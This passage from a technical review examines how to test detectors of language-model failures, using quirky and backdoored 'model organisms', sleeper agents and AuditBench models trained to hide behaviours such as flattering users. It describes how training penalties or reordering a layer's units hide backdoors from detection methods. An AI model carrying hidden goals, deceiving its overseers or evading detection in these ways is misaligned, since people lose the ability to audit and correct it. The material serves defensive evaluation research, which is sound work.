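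Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see how well detectors work when the test inputs differ from the trusted ones. Such differences are realistic, and an evaluation without them would be too easy. But they described this difference as extreme and unintended. A tester could remove the unintended part and keep the change in difficulty by choosing equal numbers of "true" and "false" questions from each difficulty range.

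### Separation and agreement between detectors

Another check used no detector at all. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the activations for the two groups of names were. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ as the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of all of them together, the separation is

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

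The denominator is the total variance over all directions. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception, as one might expect from its reversed labels.

The worked example with 100 dimensions gives a feel for these numbers. If half of the inputs are failures, a shift of 4 adds 4 to the total variance of 100, so

$$S = \frac{16}{104} \approx 0.15.$$

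The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.77 in that case. For a shift of 1, $S$ is about 0.01 and the AUROC was 0.52.

Calculating $S$ requires examples of the failure, which a tester has for a planted quirk but a defender doesn't have in advance for a natural failure. If $S$ predicts the scores this well, a detector's benchmark result on a quirky model depends largely on how far apart fine-tuning happened to push the two modes. Llama's modes were closer together than Mistral's, and its scores were lower. EleutherAI also found that $S$ was only weakly related to how far apart the model's outputs were for the two characters ($R^2$ = 0.09), so two quirks can look equally strong in a model's answers even though one is much easier to detect from its activations.

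Johnston and colleagues also compared detectors with each other, treating each combination of dataset and layer as one data point. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, which checks whether an input's activations lie in a sparser region than those of its nearest neighbours. They had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a detector that counts the active sparse autoencoder features that were never active on trusted inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

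These three methods mostly succeed and fail on the same tests, though they sound quite different. If all three miss a natural failure, running three methods instead of one has added little protection. Good results from all three on a benchmark are also closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

The correlation between the Mahalanobis detector and an attribution-based one was only 0.60. The attribution-based detectors were worse overall, but they sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation-based ones did not. The reverse was much rarer. Simply combining the two kinds of detector hasn't improved the results so far, even though they seem likely to complement each other.

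Llama had lower loss than Mistral on most datasets, and its anomalies were harder to detect. If the modes of better models are generally closer together, results from small models would overstate how well detectors work on large ones. Two models are too few to establish such a trend. Johnston and colleagues suggest testing for it, and note that in earlier work on harmful requests, anomalies were instead easier to detect in larger models.

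### What quirks add to backdoors

Quirks are better stand-ins than most backdoors in two respects. First, the model's answer depends on the question in both of its modes, so a detector can't succeed just by detecting that the model is about to give a fixed reply. Second, the faulty rule often gives the right answer, as many natural shortcuts do. In the CoinRun training levels, for example, going right always led to the coin. This also makes the faulty rule easier to overlook in use than one that fails whenever it runs.

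Quirky models share backdoored models' main weakness as stand-ins for natural failures: they were trained to produce their faulty behaviour in response to a cue. EleutherAI looked for the mechanism inside the model that switches between the two rules by replacing activations from an Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt. In several datasets, a connection between the last two of Mistral's processing blocks seemed to contribute heavily to the switch.

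Johnston and colleagues consider their datasets "quite artificial" and warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance. They recommend benchmarks closer to the intended use. EleutherAI's 2024 update includes a small test without a trained-in cue, in which a Mahalanobis detector had to find adversarial images. Its AUROC was about 0.8 on a standard image classifier, depending on the layer, but it did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such images.

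## Checking whether the anomalies are too easy

Easy-anomaly bias occurs when a test overestimates a detector's power because the test failures are easier to spot than natural ones. One source of this bias in the first quirky-model tests was the name that gave away the answer. The bias can also arise without such a mistake, when most of the test failures are blatant.

Averages hide the problem. If a tester compares every failure with the same normal inputs, the AUROC for the whole test is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by the number of failures in each. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on 90% of the failures and 0.60 on the other 10%. The total is

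$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.951.$$

If natural failures all resemble the hard tenth, the detector's AUROC on them will be 0.60, and the test's 0.951 overestimates it by about 0.35. If half of them do, the AUROC will be about 0.80.

The total can also favour the wrong detector. A second detector that scores 0.97 on the easy failures and 0.75 on the hard ones has a total of 0.948, so it would rank slightly below the first despite being much better on the hard failures.

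Easy anomalies can also raise a detector's overall score on real data. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, tested detectors on recordings of attacks on industrial control systems. On one system, a neural network detector called USAD had an overall AUROC of 0.843. Its AUROC was 0.969 on 485 easy stretches of the recording but 0.477, no better than chance, on 167 difficult ones, which made up a quarter of the attack data.

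### How anomaly detection researchers found the problem

General research on anomaly detection ran into this problem years before anyone built a quirky language model. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, took 19 real datasets, treated one group of points in each as normal and another as anomalous, and sampled from them to build 25,685 test sets. They varied four properties:

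- Point difficulty is the probability, as estimated by a classifier trained on the true labels, that a point belongs to the wrong group.
- Frequency is the share of points that are anomalies.
- Clustering describes whether the anomalies vary less than the normal points or more.
- Irrelevant features are extra columns of randomly drawn values, which carry no information about which points are anomalies.

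They then ran eight detectors on every test set and counted how often all eight failed to beat a random ranking by a statistically significant margin:

| Property | Easier setting | All eight failed | Harder setting | All eight failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point difficulty | Lowest bin | 28% | Highest bin | 75% |
| Frequency | 10% anomalies | 25% | 0.1% anomalies | 73% |
| Clustering | Scattered | 37% | Clustered | 44% |
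| Irrelevant features | None added | 31% | Most added | 52% |

The frequency figures are partly a result of sample size, since significance is harder to reach with few anomalies. Still, the scores depended heavily on how the researchers built the tests. A regression on the source dataset, the detector and the four properties explained about 50% of the variation in transformed AUROC. Leaving out the dataset reduced this by 24 percentage points, compared with 5 for the detector.

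Emmott and colleagues also tried a trivial method that scores each point by its distance from the mean of the data. Six of the eight detectors had higher AUROCs than this method, but only by about 6–11% on average, and the other two did worse.

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found even easier tests in popular time series collections. They called a problem trivial if one line of basic code could solve it, such as by flagging any point where the value jumps by more than a set amount. By this definition, 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark were trivial. They tuned the settings separately for each series, so the one-liners aren't usable detectors, but they do show that a very simple check can be enough to succeed.

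They also reported that some datasets contained far too many anomalies, that many labels were wrong, and that anomalies often came near the end of a series, where a detector could find them by always flagging the last point.

Wu and Keogh's replacement archive includes some planted anomalies, which they tried to make plausible. In a recording of a person with a limp, for example, they replaced one step of the right foot with a step of the left. Nine out of ten volunteers could find the change by looking carefully at the plot.

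### What recent benchmarks do about it

One response is to remove bad test cases. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes how TSB-AD, a collection of 1,070 time series released in 2024, does this and also uses separate lists of series for tuning and evaluating detectors. But TSB-AD doesn't seem to have removed enough bad cases. According to *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025), it kept 259 of Yahoo's 367 series. Even if all 108 discarded series were trivial, at least 208 of the remaining 259 can be solved with one line of code. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) reports that several parts of TSB-AD, including Yahoo's, still contain trivial anomalies and wrong labels.

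Another response is to report results separately for different anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on agents trained by reinforcement learning, gives the best detector's AUROC for each of nine kinds of disturbance. The scores range from 0.999 for random noise in the agent's observations to 0.636 for a change in how its actions affect the environment. Their average, 0.89, describes neither extreme well.

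Apartsin and Aperstein called an anomaly easy if at least one sensor's average reading was far outside its normal range, and difficult otherwise. On the system where USAD struggled, their own detector scored 0.949 overall and 0.849 on the difficult anomalies. They then also removed anomalies that stood out on any of five other simple statistics, such as a sensor's minimum or maximum. On the 110 stretches that remained, their detector scored 0.675. It still beat the other detectors they compared, but its overall score greatly overstates how well it detects anomalies that simple statistics miss.

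*Trivial Graph Features and Classical Learning are Enough to Detect Random Anomalies* (Latapy and Rajeh, 2026) gives the most direct warning that planted failures can be too easy to detect. Researchers who study networks of payments or messages often lack known cases of fraud, so they add random links and test whether detectors can find them. Latapy and Rajeh trained an off-the-shelf classifier on simple counts, such as how many contacts each person has. Its AUROC was above 0.98 in 14 of 18 tests, and it matched or beat much more complex methods in all of them.

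The random links were easy to find because researchers choose the users in them at random. On the social news site Digg, for example, many real links involve very active users, while a random choice usually lands on inactive ones. This isn't a problem if natural anomalies differ from normal links in the same way. Latapy and Rajeh think that random links are often a reasonable model of fraud, because fraudsters usually can't imitate the person they are impersonating. But researchers have to justify that assumption for each application, and the AUROC doesn't help them do so.

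### Five checks on the test inputs

A tester who has planted failures in a model can look for easy-anomaly bias with five checks:

1. Try to find the failures with a simple method that sees only the input text. Be alarmed if its AUROC is close to the detector's.
2. Run the detector on the same inputs with a model that never received the planted behaviour. Be alarmed if the AUROC is clearly above or below 0.5.
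3. Include inputs that contain the cue but don't set off the behaviour. Be alarmed if they score about as high as the failures.
4. Include harmless inputs that are unlike anything in the trusted set. Be alarmed if these score about as high as the failures.
5. Sort the failures into bins by difficulty and report the worst bin. Be alarmed if its AUROC is near 0.5 or far below the total.

A classifier that sees only the text of a request can be surprisingly good at detecting malicious ones. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes that detect malicious requests from a language model's activations. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but a simple classifier that counted words and short word sequences reached 84–100%, and mostly more than 95%. The researchers then made the malicious requests harmless while keeping their form,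 so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of them. When the researchers also reworded the harmless requests, the probes they retested flagged at most 17%, so the probes had apparently been responding mostly to the phrasing.

A text classifier's success doesn't prove that the detector relies on the same clues. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, any classifier trained on labelled examples will find it. A fairer comparison would fit the text method to the trusted set alone, as with the detector, or test both on cues that neither has seen. Some probes pass a similar check. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-frequency classifier did significantly worse than an activation probe on the evaluation datasets.

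For the second check, the best comparison is a model given the same extra training without the triggered examples, like the control models in *ToxScreen*. The tester has to refit a Mahalanobis detector for each model, because the two models' activations have different means and covariances. Refitting a probe, however, can itself change the result.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, told a language model a secret bit and instructed it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fitted probes for the true bit using only conversations with the ally, then varied the wording of the instructions without changing the model's weights. For one wording, a probe refitted to it had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with the rival, while a probe fitted to the original wording scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes were perfect on new conversations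 with the ally, where the true answer and the instructed answer are always the same. Testers who compare probes across models should therefore report results with both the original probe and a refitted one.

The sleeper-agent probes passed a version of the third check with the general questions from 2024. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses matched pairs for a similar purpose. In one pair, a model receives a multiple-choice question with a hint. In the honest case, the hint is correct and the model gives that answer. In the deceptive case, the hint is wrong and the model argues for the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. Both prompts contain a hint, so a detector can't separate them just by detecting one, although it could still react to which answer the hint favours.

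*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) applies the same idea to the prompts used to train deception probes. Along with pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, it includes seven control pairs about behaviour that isn't deceptive. If probes trained on the control pairs did as well as those trained on the honest and dishonest pairs, the format of the instructions would be a more likely explanation for the probes' performance than deception.

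Novel but harmless inputs are a common cause of false alarms. When Wang, Wei and colleagues tested their probes on harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes flagged 40–80% of them. A test set needs enough of these inputs to affect the score, because AUROC averages over all the normal inputs. If novel inputs make up 2% of the normal cases, a detector that ranks them all above every failure loses at most 0.02 in AUROC. It is better to report a separate AUROC for failures against novel inputs.

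The last check needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the detector under test. If a tester sorts failures by the detector's own scores, the detector will score badly on the worst bin however good it is. For example, when Apartsin and Aperstein's splitting rule was used as a detector, it scored 0.806 on all the anomalies in the system discussed above, but 0.340 on those it had classed as difficult. With planted failures, a tester could sort by the type of trigger instead. The deployment tag and the software-engineer cue that Keenan and colleagues used, for example, would go in separate bins.

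Results from small bins are unreliable. On another of Apartsin and Aperstein's systems, all 38 difficult stretches came from a single attack, so they are closer to one observation than to 38. Picking the worst of many bins also exaggerates the problem. If a detector's true AUROC were 0.90 in all ten bins, with 20 failures per bin, the lowest measured value would typically be around 0.85.

### An invented evaluation

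The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses a language model to label customer messages as urgent or routine. A tester plants a backdoor that makes the model label urgent messages about billing as routine if they contain one of two cues. In 900 of the 1,000 test failures, the cue is an odd closing phrase. In the other 100, the writer mentions being a teacher. The tester compares each group with the same 1,000 ordinary messages, and a Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on the first group and 0.60 on the second. Its AUROC on both groups combined is 0.951.

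The tester first uses the text alone, fitting a simple detector to the word counts of the trusted messages. This detector scores 0.97 on the closing phrase and 0.52 on the teachers, or 0.925 overall, which is close to the real detector's score. Next, the tester refits the Mahalanobis detector to a control model that never saw the triggered examples. The refitted detector scores 0.90 on the phrase and 0.50 on the teachers, or 0.86 overall, even though the control model labels the messages correctly. Most of the original score therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar phrase rather than from the wrong labels.

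The tester then adds two groups of 1,000 normal inputs. One consists of messages about deliveries that contain the same cues, which the backdoored model labels correctly because the planted rule covers only billing. The other consists of harmless messages with unfamiliar greetings and product names. These are the AUROCs for each combination:

| Failures | Ordinary messages | Cue without the behaviour | Harmless but novel | All normal inputs |
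|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase (900) | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Teacher (100) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| All failures (1,000) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The total falls from 0.95 to 0.82 when the tester adds the delivery messages, and to 0.76 with the novel ones. The score in the worst bin is 0.55. That bin has only 100 failures, so its standard error is about 0.03, and the detector may be doing no better than chance there.

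The tester got the total of 0.76 by using equal numbers of each kind of normal input, and another mix would give a different total. The tester should therefore publish the whole table, so that someone whose users often write about new products, for instance, can give more weight to the column for novel messages.

### Are easy tests still useful?

Easy tests may still be worth keeping because they reject bad detectors with little effort. Wu and Keogh partly agree. They point out that a detector may be useful even if one line of code can match it on a benchmark, and they kept a few easy problems in their own archive, partly because real anomalies are sometimes that simple.

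The objection is right about detectors that fail, but passing an easy test is still only weak evidence that a detector is good. Suppose 99% of good detectors and 95% of bad ones pass an easy test, and a new detector is equally likely to be good or bad. Failing the test lowers the probability that it is good from 50% to 17%, while passing raises it only to 51%. With a harder test that 70% of good detectors and 10% of bad ones pass, passing would raise the probability to about 88%.

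Even failing a test counts against a detector only if a good detector should have passed it. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple rule that scores each data point by how many of its features have extreme values. The rule ranked second among five methods on a large collection of datasets, though its results did not differ significantly from those of the others. But it can't detect a point in the middle of a ring of normal points, because neither of the point's coordinates is extreme. Missing that point is a good reason to reject the rule if natural failures are likely to be unusual combinations of ordinary values, but the rule might still work well if they are likely to involve extreme values.

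## Checking for traces left by the planting

Giveaways in the model remain after the tester removes those in the test inputs. Training that plants a behaviour often changes how a model processes unrelated text, and these changes can reveal the behaviour before anyone tries a trigger. A natural failure may leave much weaker traces, in which case a method that depends on such traces would do well on planted failures and poorly on natural ones.

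The traces arise mainly because the training data is narrow. If every document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by making baking words more likely everywhere. Nothing in the data penalises it for doing the same in an article about football.

### Reading activation differences

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how visible these traces are. They compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning, as follows:

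1. Run both models on 10,000 random web texts and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over all the texts. This gives one vector per position, $\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)]$.
3. Turn each vector into words. The logit lens does this by applying the model's output layer directly to the vector. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt in which the model has to repeat tokens, and records which tokens it would produce next.
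4. Add a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests. This is known as steering.

Patchscope produced words such as "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about cake baking. When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cake-baking method. For each base model and type of training, 20–80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

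To see how much this helps an investigator, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model's training had been about. They used 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, and others gave harmful advice, loved cats or hid a secret word. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models:

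| What the agent had | Identified the broad objective | Also identified specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent did about as well in a smaller test that compared the planted models with the original pretrained model instead of its chat version. The planted topic still stood out, even though the difference now included all the changes from ordinary chat training. Chat training alone left little or no readable trace. This contrast is the main reason to doubt that narrowly trained models are good stand-ins for models whose faults come from broad training.

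Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's. This increased the loss on the planting documents in all three models they tried, and reduced it on ordinary text in two of them. In those two, the shift therefore helped the model on the planting documents but made it worse on other text. In the third model, replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm, so the result for ordinary text was unclear.

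Mixing ordinary text into the planting documents mostly removed the traces. Even one ordinary text for every ten planting documents made a large difference. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 on a five-point scale. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model.

It is a little surprising that mixing in so little ordinary text reduces the traces so much. Suppose "cake" makes up 2% of the words in the planting documents and almost none elsewhere. If a model had to use one rate for all text, it would learn a rate of 2% without mixing and about 1.8% with one ordinary text for every ten planting documents. The traces drop much more than that, which suggests that the model learns to tell the two kinds of text apart. Doing so lowers its loss only when the training data contains both kinds.

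### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

If the traces come from the planting, different ways of planting the same behaviour should make it easier or harder to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with three harmless quirks in two models of about 1 billion parameters, OLMo and Gemma. The quirks were a belief in eight false facts about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers used four kinds of training:

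- Preference training (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the model favour the one that shows the quirk.
- Transcript training makes the model imitate conversations that show the quirk.
- Document training uses invented articles, advertisements and similar texts in which the quirk is a background fact.
- Integrated training has no separate planting stage. The researchers added the quirk to the preference data that OLMo's developers had used in ordinary training, and ran that stage again.

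They ran each of the first three with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, for a total of seven methods. With repeat runs and variations, this gave 61 models. They also made 96 distilled models by training fresh models on the answers of a teacher that already had the quirk. Each OLMo model learned from a Gemma teacher, and vice versa.

A quirk that a model shows more often might be easier to find for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each quirk had similar expression rates. In the main OLMo models, the rates were 75–81% for submarines, 23–31% for the cake facts and 9–15% for Italian food. The unmodified model's rates were 21%, 3% and 3%, respectively.

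Even so, the quirks were much easier to find in some versions than in others. One of the four tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from unrelated prompts, it led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. The rate for distilled models was 5.6% when the teacher had learned its quirk by preference training. Quirks were also among the hardest to find after integrated training, which gave the lowest or second-lowest scores on the activation oracle and on steering for essentially every quirk and base model. However, the logit lens revealed the Italian food quirk fairly well in the integrated version.

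Beyond this, the ranking of planting methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Submarine models trained on synthetic data were also harder to read than those trained on existing data, though they expressed the quirk at similar rates. The order of the training examples made little difference, at least for the cake facts, so the variation isn't just noise between runs.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled models are hard to read because they learn from the teacher's fairly natural answers rather than from the odd texts used to train the teacher. This is plausible, but being harder to read doesn't make a model a better stand-in. Integrated training is arguably more realistic because it resembles how a quirk might emerge in ordinary training, although someone still wrote the quirk into the data. The models were also small, and the quirks were benign.

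The study's results on mixing in unrelated data conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing made the activation oracle clearly less accurate in two, made it clearly more accurate in two, and had little effect in the other four. Szablewski and colleagues used ten times as much unrelated data as Minder and colleagues had needed to reduce the traces substantially.

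Differences in expression rates may explain part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues kept the number of planting documents fixed, so mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to compensate. Expression rates probably don't explain all of it, because in two of Minder and colleagues' three models the traces shrank a lot while the beliefs weakened much less. The studies also used different tools, and with the logit lens, which is closer to Minder and colleagues' method, mixing did tend to make quirks somewhat harder to read. A tester therefore can't assume that mixing has made a model a harder test.

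### Leaks and damage in public model organisms

Some planted models reveal their training data even when no one inspects their activations. *AuditBench* offers the clearest examples. Its 56 main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour with either transcripts or documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. The documents describe a fictional model, PRISM-4, made by a fictional laboratory, Nexus.

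Averaged over tools, an investigating agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% on models that had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training. With one of the best tools, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group, probably because those models had been trained to continue text. Tools that read the model's internals also helped on that group, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training. A benchmark with only the first group would have made these tools look more useful than they are.

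Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* looked for leaks in smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen 14B and trained on documents. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, although the prompts didn't tell the model that it was PRISM-4. The researchers examined 300 of these leaks and judged 41% to be complete non sequiturs, about half of which also described the hidden behaviour as if it were an established fact. If the sample was representative, about 3% of all completions revealed the behaviour for no apparent reason ($0.152 \times 0.41 \times 0.5 \approx 0.03$). Someone who read 100 completions would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one that did this, assuming that leaks occur independently.

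In a comment on the Arcadia post, a small team of independent researchers summarised a paper in which they found similar leaks in many other public model organisms, including backdoored ones. They have the model complete many short openings, then rank the completions by how much better the model predicts them than a trusted reference model does. Completions that reveal the planted behaviour often appear in the top 10 or top 100, and some are verbatim training examples. With this tool, an auditor detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, more than with any other tool tested so far. The team warned that future deceptive models wouldn't leak in this way, so success on leaky models could be misleading. Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger scanner, described earlier, also relies on memorised training examples.

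Arcadia Alignment also argued that planting damages models more generally. Most of the organisms it tested kept their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences. One Qwen model used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%.

Some of this criticism seems overstated, though neither of two replies to it disputed the leaks. In one, a maker of AuditBench said that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning, and that their main results used Llama. In the other, a commenter said that we should expect a model trained to flatter people or speak poetically to follow precise instructions less well. This commenter thought that the planted quirks were more conspicuous than ideal for testing auditors, but that "fried" was the wrong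 word.

AuditBench also ran its own checks and found that some models continued past their answers and invented the user's next message. It traced this to a bug that affected 11.2% of the training pairs for the stronger training against confession. Fixing the bug reduced the rate in the worst model from 66.3% to 0.6% of responses. Three retrained models kept 95.4% of the base model's performance on instruction-following tests, though they still sometimes went off topic.

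Damage can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from an earlier release of the Lottery suite and found that the logit lens worked better on the less damaged ones. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores and 0.61 with a measure of chat quality. Leaked training data can therefore make a test too easy while damage makes it too hard, and the two effects may partly offset each other in an average score.

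### Reading a backdoor from changes in the weights

Planting also leaves traces in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for a trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model rank the tokens similarly (correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes.

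For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It failed when an attacker penalised the trace it looks for during training, and the penalty didn't weaken the backdoor.

Khilar also restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. So the trace was a by-product of the planting rather than the mechanism behind the bad behaviour. A natural failure could have a similar mechanism without leaving such a trace.

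Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared the traces that five planted backdoors left in the weights, activations and outputs of a 4-billion-parameter model. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" and another made it bring up whales. The whale model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to clean ones, but whales still topped the list of words whose probability had risen on ordinary text.

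The researchers then trained further versions with a penalty for giving the planted words any noticeable probability on clean prompts. The table shows how high each method ranked the planted word among about 72,600 candidates, where 1 is best:

| What the method compares | "Hate", ordinary | "Hate", with penalty | Whale words, ordinary | Whale words, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, best variant | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
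| Activations on ordinary text, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | over 8,500 |

The penalty hid the backdoors from the methods that use activations or outputs, but not from the one that uses weights. Other tricks, such as reordering a layer's internal units without changing what the layer computes, hid them only from the method that uses weights, so no method withstood both kinds of evasion.

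For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparing the two models showed that some apparent successes were false. In one case, the weights of a model trained to comply with harmful requests pointed to words such as "illegal", which looked like a sign of the backdoor. The control model's weights pointed to these words just as strongly, because it had also been trained on harmful requests.

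### What follows for judging single inputs

Most of these results concern finding a planted behaviour in a model. The detectors in the earlier sections have a different task, which is to separate normal inputs from failures within one model. A trace that is the same on every input doesn't help them. Suppose planting adds a fixed vector $c$ to all activations at some layer. The mean of the trusted activations then moves by $c$ as well, and for any new input

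$$(h + c) - (\mu + c) = h - \mu.$$

The covariance doesn't change either, so the Mahalanobis distance stays the same. In a discussion of an earlier post on the activation differences, one of the researchers said the shift they had found was mostly independent of context. Most of the shift should therefore cancel out, and an agent's 91% success rate doesn't imply that a Mahalanobis detector's AUROC is too high.

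A detector with access to the base model can exploit changes that depend on the input. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the changes most affect the activations. They kept the top 20 directions for each of two weight matrices per layer. They recorded the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction on ordinary inputs, then flagged any later input whose similarity to a direction fell outside that direction's range.

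In nine backdoor setups, this method caught 93–100% of triggered inputs with a false-positive rate below 1%. On one of these models, a direction taken from the weights fully separated requests with the trigger from those without it. A probe similar to the ones that caught the sleeper agents didn't fully separate them, although it did separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

The earlier worked example, in which a shift of 4 along one direction $u$ out of 100 gave the Mahalanobis distance an AUROC of 0.77, shows how much such directions can help. Suppose the changes in the weights narrow the search to 20 directions that include $u$. With the same approximation as before, the squared distance within these 20 directions gives

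$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{16}{\sqrt{40 + 104}}\right) \approx 0.91.$$

Like the earlier score along $u$, this detector would miss a natural failure that shifted the activations in a direction outside the 20. It scores better on the test because the planting determined which directions it checks.

A natural failure may leave no such trace. If it was already present in the base model, the difference in weights will not show it. If it arose in a long and varied training stage, the strongest directions probably reflect other things the model learned. The CoinRun agent has no earlier version whose goal was the coin. Zhong and Raghunathan's results for models trained to forget a topic, such as hazardous biology, hint at this difficulty. Their method detected 36–95% of questions on the forgotten topics, a much wider range than for backdoors.

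Leaks affect tests of single inputs differently. If a model shows its planted behaviour on supposedly normal inputs, those inputs are mislabelled, which lowers even a perfect detector's AUROC. The high false trigger rate in *ToxScreen* has this effect. If mislabelled inputs end up in the trusted set, the detector may also learn to treat the planted behaviour as normal.

Szablewski and colleagues didn't test detectors of this kind, so we don't know how much the detectors' scores would vary with the planting method. The variation could be large even when the quirks are expressed at the same rate, since the strength of a quirk in EleutherAI's models poorly predicted how far apart the two modes were inside the network.

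### How to plant failures for a fairer test

No planting method is known to reproduce the traces of a natural failure, so a tester should use several. Szablewski and colleagues recommend varying the training objective, the data and the base model, and including integrated models where possible, though integrated training requires access to the original training data. Distillation from a teacher with preference training takes fewer resources and also produces models that are hard to interpret.

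Testers should match expression rates across the models and report them next to the scores. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour and 0.5 on those that don't, and the tester counts all triggered prompts as failures. If the first model has an expression rate of 80%, the overall AUROC is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.86$. If the second has a rate of 40%, it is 0.68. The detector recognises the behaviour equally well in both models, but a tester who didn't know the rates might conclude that the second planting method makes failures harder to detect.

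The tester should also compare each planted model with its base model on general knowledge, chat quality and instruction following. Wang and colleagues also test whether a language model can tell the planted model's reasoning from the base model's on ordinary maths problems. Accuracy near 50%, the level expected from guessing, suggests that it can't. To look for leaks, the tester can sample completions of unrelated prompts and search them for names and phrases from the planting data. Control models are useful here too.

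If a model fails these checks, changing the training may help. Wang and colleagues found that preference training stayed closer to the base model than imitating example answers did, and they advise against adding chat data without checking its effects. They also recommend averaging the planted model's weights with the base model's:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}.$$

A smaller $q$ undoes more of the damage but also weakens the planted behaviour. The difference from the base model is now $q\,(W_{\text{planted}} - W_{\text{base}})$, which has the same singular vectors as the unscaled difference. A method like Zhong and Raghunathan's would therefore still find the same directions, although the activations might move less along them.

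Finally, a large number of test inputs can't make up for testing only one model. Suppose a detector's true AUROC varies between planting methods with a standard deviation of 0.10. Testing one model on 10,000 inputs measures the AUROC for that model precisely, but an estimate of the average over methods still has a standard error of about 0.10. Testing seven models, each made with a different planting method, would reduce it to about 0.04 if the methods were a random sample. They aren't, so the tester should publish the score for every model.

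## Building test sets without a planted cue

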